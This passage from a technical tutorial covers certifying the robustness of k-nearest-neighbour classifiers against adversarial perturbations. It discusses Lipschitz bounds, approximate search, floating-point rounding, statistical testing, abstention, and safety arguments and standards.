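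Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 never moves two images further apart, so a certificate for an image within the range stays valid if the program clips its inputs. If the certificate relies on these limits, the developer can check that the running system enforces them by sending it an image with a pixel value of 1.2.

### Certificates in feature space

Pixel distances are a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so many systems run k-NN on the outputs of a neural network instead. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes the usual arrangement. The developer trains a network, freezes its weights, passes every training example through it and stores the outputs of one layer, called learned features. The same network then processes each new input, and k-NN compares the resulting features with the stored ones.

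The verifiers work on learned features as on any others, but the radius they give is a distance between features. To convert it, the developer needs a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how much the network f can stretch distances:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose the label stays the same for every change in the features smaller than R. A change δ to the input changes the features by at most L|δ|, which is smaller than R whenever |δ| is smaller than R/L. A feature radius of 2 with L = 10 therefore gives an input radius of 0.2.

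The input radius depends only on the ratio of the feature radius to L. Dividing every feature by 10 would lower L to 1 and the feature radius to 0.2, so the input radius would stay the same. Readers therefore can't calculate the input radius from a feature radius reported without L.

Usable values of L are hard to obtain. The easy method multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer stretches distances, but the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each stretches distances by up to a factor of 2, so the product is 4, although together they leave every distance unchanged. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million while the true value is still 1, and a feature radius of 2 gives an input radius of only about 0.000002.

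Measuring the stretch on sample inputs can underestimate L, because the samples may miss the pair of inputs that the network stretches most. If L is too low, the certified radius can be too large. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) lists methods that range from a quick calculation for one linear layer to integer programming for whole ReLU networks. Computing the smallest valid L for a ReLU network is NP-hard.

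A developer can also train the network to have a small L. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel judged in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that such attempts had either made networks harder to train or improved robustness only marginally. Researchers have since designed many networks for certification, but the developer still has to check that the features separate the classes well enough to give a useful ratio.

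A developer can avoid a global L in two ways. The first is to bound L only inside the ball they want to certify, where the network may stretch distances much less. The second is to run interval arithmetic through the network, which turns a box of inputs into a box of features, and give that box to a k-NN verifier such as NAVe. The intervals tend to widen at every layer, so the second method works best for small boxes and shallow networks.

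### Deep k-NN, a defence without a certificate

Papernot and McDaniel proposed Deep k-NN, which uses nearest neighbours to defend neural networks. It finds the 75 nearest training examples at every layer and counts how many disagree with each candidate label. A prediction's "credibility" is the share of a separate set of correctly labelled examples whose counts are at least as high as the prediction's. Low credibility is meant to expose manipulated inputs.

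They also attacked the defence themselves, by changing an image until its first-layer features resembled those of an image from another class. On MNIST, with l∞ changes of up to 0.3, the attack succeeded for 19.6 per cent of inputs, and they considered many of the altered images ambiguous to people too.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a stronger attack by replacing the all-or-nothing vote with a smooth approximation. This let them use gradients to move an image towards examples of another class at all layers together. At a radius of 0.2, their attack reduced Deep k-NN's accuracy from 98.83 per cent to 17.44 per cent, whereas the earlier attack had left it at 88.91 per cent. At 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

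Deep k-NN came without a certified radius, and its credibility score gave only partial protection against attack. Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 91.15 per cent and still let through 28 per cent of the altered images at radius 0.2, although Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise credibility.

### Distances that vary from place to place

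A learned linear distance uses the same matrix everywhere, so the exact methods for 1-NN still apply. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) lets the matrix depend on the input, so a feature can have a large weight in one region and almost none in another. The boundaries between cells are then no longer flat, but a version of the triangle-inequality argument still works.

Touza proves that moving the input by δ changes its distance to any stored example by at most κ|δ|, where κ depends on how strongly and how quickly the weights can vary. The gap between two distances therefore shrinks by at most 2κ|δ|. The same k neighbours vote, and the label stays the same, as long as

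2κ|δ| < (distance to neighbour k + 1) − (distance to neighbour k).

κ is 1 for ordinary Euclidean distance, but the formula gives a κ of more than 1,200 with the settings in Touza's experiments. A gap of 1 then certifies a radius of at most about 0.0004 on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which is probably smaller than the measurement error of any laboratory instrument.

The paper reports accuracy under random noise but no certified radii. With noise of half a standard deviation in each feature, accuracy fell by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for plain Euclidean distance. The bound is a valid certificate, but a developer who needs a usable radius would do better with a single matrix.

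### When the index misses a neighbour

Comparing an input with every stored example takes time, so large systems use an index that examines only some of them. Sitawarin and colleagues name FAISS and ScaNN as popular libraries for such searches. Deep k-NN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to place similar examples in the same group. It compares the input only with examples in the input's own group, so it misses any true neighbour in another group.

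A certificate can fail if the index misses a single example. In the four-point example, 1-NN labels every input within 0.707 of z = (0, 0) as A. The input (0.5, 0.3) is 0.58 from z, and its nearest example is (0, 1), at a distance of 0.86. If the index misses that example, the nearest remaining one is (2, 0), at 1.53, slightly closer than (0, −1.2) at 1.58, and the label becomes B. The index may well find (0, 1) when the input is z itself, so a correct result at z does not guarantee correct results elsewhere in the ball.

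A neighbour missed by the search index has the same effect as a deleted training record, so the vote count for edited training data also applies here. A 7-NN vote of 6 to 1, which survives two edits, also survives an index that misses at most two of the nine nearest examples. To use this result, the developer needs a limit on misses that holds for every input, but libraries usually report average recall. With k = 10, a recall of 99 per cent means one missed neighbour in every ten searches on average.

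Some indexes guarantee that the example they return is at most c times as far away as the true nearest one. This is enough for a certificate if the classes are far enough apart. Let d be the distance from the input to the nearest example of its own class and D the distance to the nearest example of any other class. After a move of length r, the index returns an example no farther away than c(d + r), while every example of another class is at least D − r away. The 1-NN label is therefore stable for

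r < (D − cd) / (1 + c).

For z, d = 1 and D = 2. An exact search gives a certified radius of 0.5. An approximate search gives 0.43 when c = 1.1, 0.2 when c = 1.5, and no certified radius when c = 2.

Many such guarantees are probabilistic and assume that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the index's random choices. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) presents algorithms that stay correct even when an attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. One of its methods uses "fair" search, which avoids favouring particular outputs and so reveals little about the random choices. A 2017 algorithm by Sankowski and Wygocki, cited in *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026), searches "without false negatives", meaning that it never misses an example within a chosen distance. These guarantees cover only the search,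 so the developer still has to combine them with a margin between the classes.

For many databases, the simplest solution is to compare the input with every stored example. Comparing an image with all 60,000 MNIST training images takes about 47 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits, and round each result to fit. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits and a 64-bit number about sixteen. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the simple example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

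Rounding can make a comparison between neighbours wrong. Fast code often computes the squared distance |x − y|² as |x|² − 2x·y + |y|², because a computer can then process many examples in one matrix multiplication. Suppose there is one feature, with the input at 10,000, an A example at 10,001 and a B example at 9,998. The true squared distances are 1 and 4. The squares of the feature values are close to 100 million, where consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, and the formula gives 0 for both examples. The label then depends on the order of the data, although the A example is nearer. Subtracting before squaring gives the correct values of 1 and 4.

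Rounding errors can break certificates for neural networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, darkened images until a complete verifier could only just certify them, then searched for tiny changes that would flip the label. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same network operations, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a label-flipping change that the verifier had ruled out. The search succeeded for 8 of the 64 images on one implementation and 32 on another, so whether a certificate holds can depend on the implementation.

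Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022) broke exact certificates for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a single flat boundary. In about half of their attempts on random classifiers with many features, they found a change to the input that was within the computed radius but altered the label. Rounding in the measured size of the change accounts for part of that success rate. When they used a safe upper bound on the size instead, the rate was about 5 per cent.

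This result applies directly to 1-NN with one stored example of each class, because that classifier is linear and its closed-form bound is the same formula. We can safely infer that exact radii for larger databases have the same weakness, because an exact radius reaches the decision boundary and any rounding up makes it too large.

Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a reliable remedy. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose label changed within the computed radius minus 0.1. They instead use interval arithmetic, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up. Reporting the lower end of the final interval as the radius reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero.

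Careful arithmetic in the verifier does not remove rounding errors in the deployed program. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the number format or the order of additions. One network was 98.11 per cent accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent accurate when it handled one. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of this hidden behaviour.

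The proof concerns a plain sum of numbers. A squared distance is also a sum, so the order of additions can affect k-NN. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ twice gives 2²⁴, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2²⁴ + 2. However, the traps need large positive and negative terms that cancel, and squared differences are never negative. If the code subtracts before squaring, the relative error in a squared distance is at most about (d + 2)/2²⁴ for d features, by standard error analysis, whatever the order of additions. For 784 features, this is less than 0.005 per cent.

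Such an error has the same effect as an index with c = 1.00005, which reduces the radius for z only from 0.5 to 0.49996. The allowance is sound because it comes from a proven limit on the error rather than a guessed constant.

Using whole numbers avoids the problem. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values to fixed steps so that the verifier and the deployed program agree. This is easy for k-NN if pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The largest possible squared distance between two MNIST images is then about 51 million, which fits in a 32-bit integer, so every machine gets the same result.

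Rounding is a harder problem with learned features, because the networks that compute them add positive and negative terms. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a network component that never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. It also warns that common file formats for networks hide the number format and other details of the running program. If rounding can change the features by up to e, the input radius falls from R/L to (R − 2e)/L. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the combination of Lipschitz bounds and rounding error for neural networks.

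### Checking the verifier

Verifiers can contain bugs. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen two well-known neural network verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks. An error in a k-NN verifier's screening code could make it skip a stored example.

For 1-NN with Euclidean distance, a developer does not have to trust the solver, because any non-negative weights in the dual problem prove a valid radius. The verifier can save its weights, and a short separate program can recalculate the dual value with exact fractions. For the target (2, 0) in the four-point example, twice the dual value is 0.49999936 with the rounded weights 0.236 and 0.114. This is more than 0.7², so the weights prove a radius of 0.7 for that target. The program also has to confirm that every example of another class has a proof.

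Sitawarin and colleagues assume that certain exact ties do not occur, and suggest removing them by adding a little random noise to the stored examples. This produces a new classifier, so the developer has to certify and deploy the same noisy copy of the examples.

A useful final test is to attack the running system on inputs that already have certificates. If an attack changes an input's predicted label within the certified radius, the proof or the program contains an error. The best starting points for these attacks are the nearest boundary points that the exact method finds, since small errors matter most there.

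### When the database changes

A certificate applies to the stored data that the verifier used. If the clinic adds a B example at (1, 1) to the four-point database, the 1-NN radius for z falls from 0.707 to 0.5. If the clinic instead removes the A example at (0, −1.2), the radius falls to 0.671.

For 1-NN with a fixed distance, the work that the clinic has to repeat after an update depends on the type of change.

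| Change to the data | Effect on an existing certificate |
|---|---|
| Add an example with the certified label | Stays valid |
| Remove an example with a different label | Stays valid |
| Add an example with a different label | Compute a radius for the new example and keep the smaller of the two |
| Remove an example with the certified label | Repeat the proof for every target that gave this example a positive weight |
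| Correct a record's label or values | Treat as a removal followed by an addition |
| Refit the scaling constants, the distance or the network | Repeat everything |

The last row is easy to overlook. A script that recalculates each feature's range every night changes every distance in the database, even if staff have added only one record. The safest arrangement is to run the system from a frozen copy of the data and switch to a new copy only after the verifier has finished checking it.

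### Checklist

| Part of the system | Error to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | A small raw change becomes a large one | Run the verifier on the output of the deployed code, and bound the stretch of every step |
| Input limits | The program accepts values that the certificate excludes | Send values just outside the limits |
| Learned features | Someone quotes a feature radius as an input radius | Ask for a proven L, including any scaling of the features to a standard length |
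| Search index | The search misses a true neighbour | Compare it with a full search at points throughout the perturbation set, then use a guaranteed index or a full search |
| Arithmetic | Rounding reverses the order of two neighbours | Check that the code subtracts before squaring, and include a proven error allowance |
| Hardware and libraries | The same input gets different labels on different machines | Repeat near-boundary inputs with every processor type and batch size in use |
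| Ties | The label depends on the order of the data | Shuffle the stored examples and compare the labels |
| Verifier | A bug produces a false certificate | Recheck saved proofs with a separate program |
| Stored data | The records have changed since certification | Store a cryptographic hash of the data, constants and code with each certificate, and compare it when the system starts |

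## From certified inputs to a figure for the whole classifier

A certificate covers one input and the perturbation set around it. To say how a classifier will perform in service, a developer has to try to certify many inputs, count the successes and argue that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. The inference from these results to future inputs is statistical and needs its own assumptions, even though each certificate is a proof.

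### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a developer tests a classifier at a fixed radius on 1,000 labelled inputs that are not among its stored examples. For each input the classifier labels correctly, the developer runs a verifier, then runs an attack if the verifier fails to prove robustness.

| Outcome | Inputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 850 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
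| Correct, but proof and attack both fail | 40 | Counts | Counts | – |
| Correct, but the attack changes the label | 70 | Counts | – | – |
| Misclassified | 40 | – | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 96.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Accuracy under attack* is the share that it labels correctly and whose label no attack changed. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly and whose label has been proved robust. Here accuracy under attack is 89 per cent and certified accuracy is 85 per cent, so the classifier is correct and robust on between 85 and 89 per cent of the test inputs. The 4 per cent difference is the *undecided share*, the inputs with neither a successful attack nor a proof. Papers often report errors instead of accuracies, so a certified accuracy of 85 per cent becomes a verified error of 15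 per cent.

Misclassified inputs lower the certified accuracy even when their predicted labels are stable. If the verifier can certify 25 of the 40 misclassified inputs, 87.5 per cent of the predictions are provably stable, but the certified accuracy is still 85 per cent.

The undecided share can be very large. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on attacked MNIST images. At an l∞ radius of 0.1, its accuracy was 98.97 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but a verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a second network of the same design to be easy to verify. Its accuracy under attack was similar, at 98.55 per cent, and its certified accuracy was 98.53 per cent.

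### Choosing the radius to report

Rankings of classifiers can depend heavily on the radius. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared published defences for neural networks and found that changing the l2 radius on CIFAR-10 moved 17 of them by at least five places. They recommend reporting accuracy at every radius, as a curve. This is easy for 1-NN, because the exact method already gives ε* for each input. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have an ε* greater than r.

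A mean radius is a poor substitute for the curve. If every input has a radius of 1, the classifier is stable on all of them at radius 0.5. If half the inputs have a radius of 0.1 and the rest 1.9, the mean is still 1, but the classifier is stable on only half of them at radius 0.5.

### From the test set to future inputs

If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample of those that the system will meet, the certified share in service should be close to 85 per cent. It could be lower, because the sample may happen to contain too many easy inputs. For a certified share p in a sample of n inputs, an approximate 95 per cent lower confidence bound is

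p − 1.645 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The bound here is 0.85 − 0.019, or about 83 per cent. With only 100 inputs, as in many of the k-NN experiments described earlier, the same 85 per cent gives a bound of 79 per cent. The approximation is unreliable for very small samples. On the Iris dataset, 13 of 15 inputs were certified against an attacker who may have added training examples, and an exact calculation gives a bound of only 64 per cent.

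The confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error. It already counts undecided inputs as failures, so a better attack cannot lower it.

### Supporting a very low failure rate

A safety requirement might allow one failure in 10,000 inputs. If each input fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer chooses n so that this chance is at most 5 per cent when p equals the highest acceptable rate:

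n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

Zero failures in n trials therefore support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claimed failure rate is below | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Before testing, the developer has to define a failure, which could be a wrong label or any input without a certificate. MNIST has only 10,000 test images, so even a perfect result could support a failure rate no lower than about 3 in 10,000. The easily verified network of Melis and colleagues left 147 of the images uncertified or misclassified, so it falls far short of that standard. Melis and colleagues list the certified accuracy of their first network as approximately zero, but by the same calculation, ten failed proofs in a row are compatible with a true share of up to 26 per cent.

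A good classifier can easily fail a test that permits no failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) limits the risk of rejecting a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate, as well as the risk of accepting a bad one. If the permitted rate is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the classifier has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To raise this chance of passing to about 80 per cent at the same level of confidence, the developer needs roughly 195,000 trials and can allow up to 12 failures.

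Adjusting the classifier after seeing the test results weakens the conclusion. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, tested age-estimation software for shops by setting its threshold just above the highest age it estimated for any under-age person in the test. The software then passes automatically, and they acknowledge that this can make it look more reliable than it is. A developer who uses the test set to choose k has the same problem. Suppose ten candidate classifiers each fail once in 1,000 inputs on average. Each has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, but if their failures are unrelated, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. The developer should therefore fix k, the scaling and the stored data first, then test on fresh inputs.

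### When the test stops representing the service

Even a large test set is weak evidence of certified accuracy on a different population. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 95 per cent for patients under 60 and 70 per cent for older patients. A test set with 80 per cent younger patients gives an overall figure of 90 per cent. At a clinic where 60 per cent of patients are older, the figure falls to 80 per cent. Every certificate remains valid, but the clinic has a higher proportion of older patients, whose inputs are harder to certify.

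A developer who knows the clinic's mix of patients can correct the figure by weighting each group's results by its share of patients. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes such weighting for modelled operating conditions. Weighting cannot correct for a change within a group, such as a new glucose meter that gives different readings.

Trials may also be less independent than they look. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned movements. They call the usual assumption of independence "only approximate, at best" because consecutive decisions are related. Thirty thousand decisions from a few journeys are weaker evidence than one decision from each of 30,000 journeys. Similarly, ten records from one patient at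 a clinic are not ten independent trials.

Salako and Muhammad also show that reliability claims can be dangerously optimistic if the data do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Suppose 3,000 of the clinic's 30,000 test patients need a referral and the classifier makes no mistakes. This result supports an overall error rate below 1 in 10,000, but the rate of missed referrals among patients who need one could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

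An attacker who chooses the inputs can invalidate the inference. Certified accuracy allows for the worst change to each test input within the radius, but it assumes that the unaltered inputs arrive at random. If one input in 10,000 fails and an attacker finds it, the attacker can submit it every time and raise the failure rate to 100 per cent, however many random trials the developer has run.

### Certifying every live input

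A developer can run the verifier on every input in service instead of relying on an estimate from a test set. If the proof succeeds, the system returns the label. Otherwise it abstains and passes the case to a fallback, such as a doctor. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) call this online certification in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) explains the guarantee for neural networks, and it also applies to k-NN. Suppose the received input differs from the true one by at most r, and the verifier certifies the received input at radius r. The true input then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier gives both inputs the same label. An attacker who stays within the radius therefore cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one that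 the system accepts.

In the 1,000-input example, the system would accept 875 unaltered inputs, 25 of them with wrong labels, and abstain on 125. If an attacker can change every input by up to r, the system accepts at most 40 wrong labels, because only inputs that were misclassified before the attack can be accepted with a wrong label. Without abstention, there would be between 110 and 150 wrong labels. The limit of 40 comes from the test set, so it could be higher for a different population.

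The main running costs are computation and the fallback. Wang and colleagues took 8.3 seconds per image to compute exact 1-NN radii on MNIST without parallel processing, which is the relevant figure because live inputs arrive one at a time. At that speed, one server can handle about 10,000 inputs a day. That is more than enough for a clinic, but 8.3 seconds is far too long for a car that has to react to an obstacle. In the example, the clinic would spend more on doctors' time than on computation, since one patient in eight would need a manual decision.

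Abstention also gives attackers a new target. Lorenz and colleagues point out that an attacker who makes the proofs fail can shift most of the work to the fallback, which may be slow, expensive or unable to handle the load. They reduced the certified share by up to 95 percentage points by poisoning the training data of neural networks. A 1-NN classifier is vulnerable too, because adding a single training example of another class removes the certificate at radius r from every input of the original class within r of that example.

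An attacker can cause abstentions without access to the stored data by moving inputs towards the decision boundary. Moving an input by r reduces its distance from the boundary by r, so the system will abstain unless the original distance was at least 2r. The share of inputs that keep a correct, certified label under this attack is therefore the certified accuracy at 2r. On MNIST, the 1-NN classifier in the earlier comparison with prototypes had a certified accuracy of 52.1 per cent at an l2 radius of 1.5 and 23.7 per cent at radius 2. A system that certifies live images at radius 1 would accept correct labels for more than half of the unaltered images, but an attacker with the same limit could reduce this to 23.7 per cent. The fallback needs enough capacity for the abstentions an attacker can cause, which may be many more than were seen in testing.

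### How 1-NN compares with neural networks

Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 that 1-NN had a much lower verified error than a neural network on MNIST. The first two rows of the table give their comparison at an l∞ radius of 0.1. The other rows show networks trained to be certifiable.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
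| Network with conventional training | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Network with certified training, 2017 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Network with certified training, 2026 | 0.75% | 1.45% | 1.47% |

The verified error of 100 per cent means the verifier certified none of the images. The error under attack was 81.68 per cent, so the other 18.32 per cent of the images are undecided. Verification was exact for 1-NN, so no images were undecided.

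The network's three figures match those that Wong and Kolter published for a conventionally trained network, whose training does nothing to make it robust or easy to verify. Their table also lists a network trained to minimise a bound on its worst error within the radius. That network already had lower verified and ordinary errors than 1-NN. On Fashion-MNIST, its verified error was 34.53 per cent, compared with 78.25 per cent for 1-NN. The 2019 comparison therefore shows that 1-NN can be easier to certify than a conventionally trained network, but not that it is more robust than networks in general. Wang and colleagues say that they do not claim 1-NN is the better model, and that its ordinary error is too high on more complex images.

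Certified training has improved since then. The 2026 row shows the second network of Melis and colleagues, which learned from the first network's outputs with an extra training term that kept its interval bounds tight. Its verified error is about an eighteenth of the 1-NN figure. On harder images, even the best networks leave many inputs uncertified. The same training method gave a certified accuracy of 65.08 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255, but 35.84 per cent at 8/255, where a network of a different design reached 40.39 per cent. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the method's certified accuracy was 28.19 per cent at 1/255.

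Verification is still a bottleneck for such networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark built from six networks with certified training. Its builders first ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images per network. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing if run one after another.

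These undecided cases can affect which network looks better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent, with 6.58 per cent of cases undecided. For a wider version, the figures were 60.28 and 14.33 per cent. If all the undecided cases were robust, the wider network would be robust on 74.61 per cent of the images and the narrower one on 72.62 per cent, so it is unclear which is more robust.

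The organisers used 60 of these cases for the competition, deliberately including many hard ones. The best tool, again α,β-CROWN, solved 38 of them. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, and α,β-CROWN did so once.

Small networks are much easier to verify. One benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons, and three tools solved all 186 of its cases within a limit of about two minutes per case. The clinic's classifier also has five features, so the clinic could probably verify a small network completely too. It should compare the certified accuracy of 1-NN and a small network on its own records before choosing 1-NN for its exact certificates.

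## Using the certificate in a safety argument

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, evidence such as proofs and test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers usually break the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for one kind of evidence to support. A robustness certificate supports one such claim, that a label stays the same while the input varies within stated limits. Other evidence has to link that claim to harm in the physical world.

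### A complete argument for a sensor-fault classifier

Suppose an industrial mixer heats a flammable liquid, and its controller relies on a temperature sensor. Every hour, a 1-NN classifier labels the sensor "healthy" or "faulty" using four features: its noise, its drift, its response time and its disagreement with a neighbouring sensor. The liquid heats slowly, so hourly checks are frequent enough. The hazard is a fire that starts because the controller trusts a sensor that reads too low. The harmful error is therefore to accept a faulty sensor as healthy. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

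Electrical interference can make the measured features differ from their true values, so the developer sets a tolerance of 0.2 for every scaled feature. The system accepts a "healthy" label only if a verifier proves that the label is the same throughout the box of half-width 0.2 around the measured features. If the label is "faulty" or the proof fails, the controller switches to a backup sensor until an engineer has inspected the main one. A "faulty" label needs no proof, because switching to the backup is the safe action. A separate cut-off turns off the heater if the liquid gets too hot.

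The developer claims that faults in the main sensor will cause a fire less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and argues as follows:

1. Such a fire requires the sensor to become faulty, the system to accept it as healthy at the next check, and the cut-off to fail.
2. The sensor becomes faulty at most twice a year.
3. When the measured features are within the tolerance, the system can accept a faulty sensor only if the classifier would label its true features "healthy".
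4. The measured features fall outside the tolerance in at most 1 check in 500.
5. The classifier labels the true features "healthy" for fewer than 1 faulty sensor in 1,000.
6. The cut-off fails at most once in every 100 times the mixer needs it, and its failures are unrelated to the classifier's.
7. The expected number of fires is therefore at most 2 × (1/500 + 1/1,000) × 1/100 = 0.00006 a year, or one in about 17,000 years.

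The certificate supports step 3, because the true features then lie inside the certified box and get the same label. Step 5 relies on a laboratory test of 3,000 faulty sensors, whose features the developer measured with precise reference instruments. The classifier labelled all of them "faulty", which supports a mislabelling rate for faulty sensors below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

Suppose the exact method for 1-NN shows that a change within the tolerance could turn 45 of those 3,000 labels into "healthy". If the system accepted labels without a certificate, the developer would have to count all 45 as failures and could conclude only that the rate is below about 1.9 per cent. The estimated risk would then rise to one fire in about 2,400 years, which does not meet the claim. Requiring a certificate reduces the estimated risk by a factor of seven.

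The certified share determines how often the mixer needs its fallback. If the verifier certifies 94 per cent of healthy sensors, hourly checks will trigger up to ten needless inspections a week. A verifier that certified 97 per cent would halve the inspections but leave the estimated fire risk unchanged, because both verifiers are sound. Frequent false alarms could still reduce safety by tempting staff to switch the check off. The largest part of the estimated risk comes from step 4, the measurement errors that exceed the tolerance. The developer could reduce this part by certifying a wider box, but fewer healthy sensors would then pass.

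### Premises that need other evidence

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The label is constant within the tolerance | Robustness certificate |
| The tolerance covers nearly all measurement errors | Instrument specifications and repeated measurements |
| The label is correct | Tests on sensors with known faults |
| The tested faults resemble future ones | Maintenance records and a review by engineers |
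| The deployed program matches the certified classifier | Checks of preprocessing, search, arithmetic and stored data |
| The stored examples are genuine and correctly labelled | Records of their origin, plus a poisoning certificate for a limited number of edits |
| The backup sensor and cut-off work when needed | Reliability tests and a search for shared causes of failure |

A robustness proof does not show that a stable label is correct, however large the certified radius. Suppose residue from the liquid coats every sensor in the mixer, and they all read 20 degrees too low. The main sensor's reading still matches the neighbouring sensor's and its noise looks normal, so the nearest stored example is one labelled healthy. The verifier may then certify that wrong label with a large radius.

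If the laboratory test included no coated sensors, the figure of 1 in 1,000 does not apply to them. The residue could also prevent the cut-off from detecting the heat, which would violate step 6's assumption that the two failures are unrelated. Storing examples of coated sensors would not help much, because their features look like those of healthy ones. The mixer needs a different kind of measurement, such as the heater's power consumption. An engineer who knows the process might foresee this problem, but no verifier could find it in the stored data.

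### What standards and laws require

None of the standards and laws described below requires a developer to prove that a k-NN classifier is robust. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers robustness proofs in the most detail. It is an international standard on the use of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification. Developers who follow it describe the system mathematically, state a requirement and run a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For stability, they must specify at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold.

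The standard also warns that a stability criterion relies on knowing the expected output in advance, and that a proof about one test input does not extend to others. Both warnings apply to k-NN. The standard, which is voluntary, covers only neural networks, so a k-NN developer can use its procedure but cannot claim to conform to it. A draft companion standard on statistical methods, Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, also covers only neural networks.

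In aviation, formal proof is one possible way to meet a requirement. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has published guidance on machine learning that includes "learning assurance", the evidence that a developer trained and tested a model properly. The agency then studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft equipment, in a project called ForMuLA. According to EASA, the 2023 project report shows that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. Collins Aerospace (2023) calls them "anticipated means of compliance", meaning an applicant could use them but might also satisfy the regulator another way.

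ForMuLA concentrated on neural networks, but its conclusions apply to machine learning in general, so they are relevant to k-NN. Its practical example was a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. Ground staff use the estimates to plan maintenance, so an error does not immediately affect an aircraft in flight. The project found that the tools need further development before they can handle large models.

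EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International are still writing a more specific aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time, they expected to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The target is now 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). Until publication, developers cannot know how much weight the final text will give to formal proof.

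ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is not limited to particular AI methods. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The standard instead calls for developers to write an assurance argument for each project. A k-NN certificate could be part of the evidence, as could ordinary test results.

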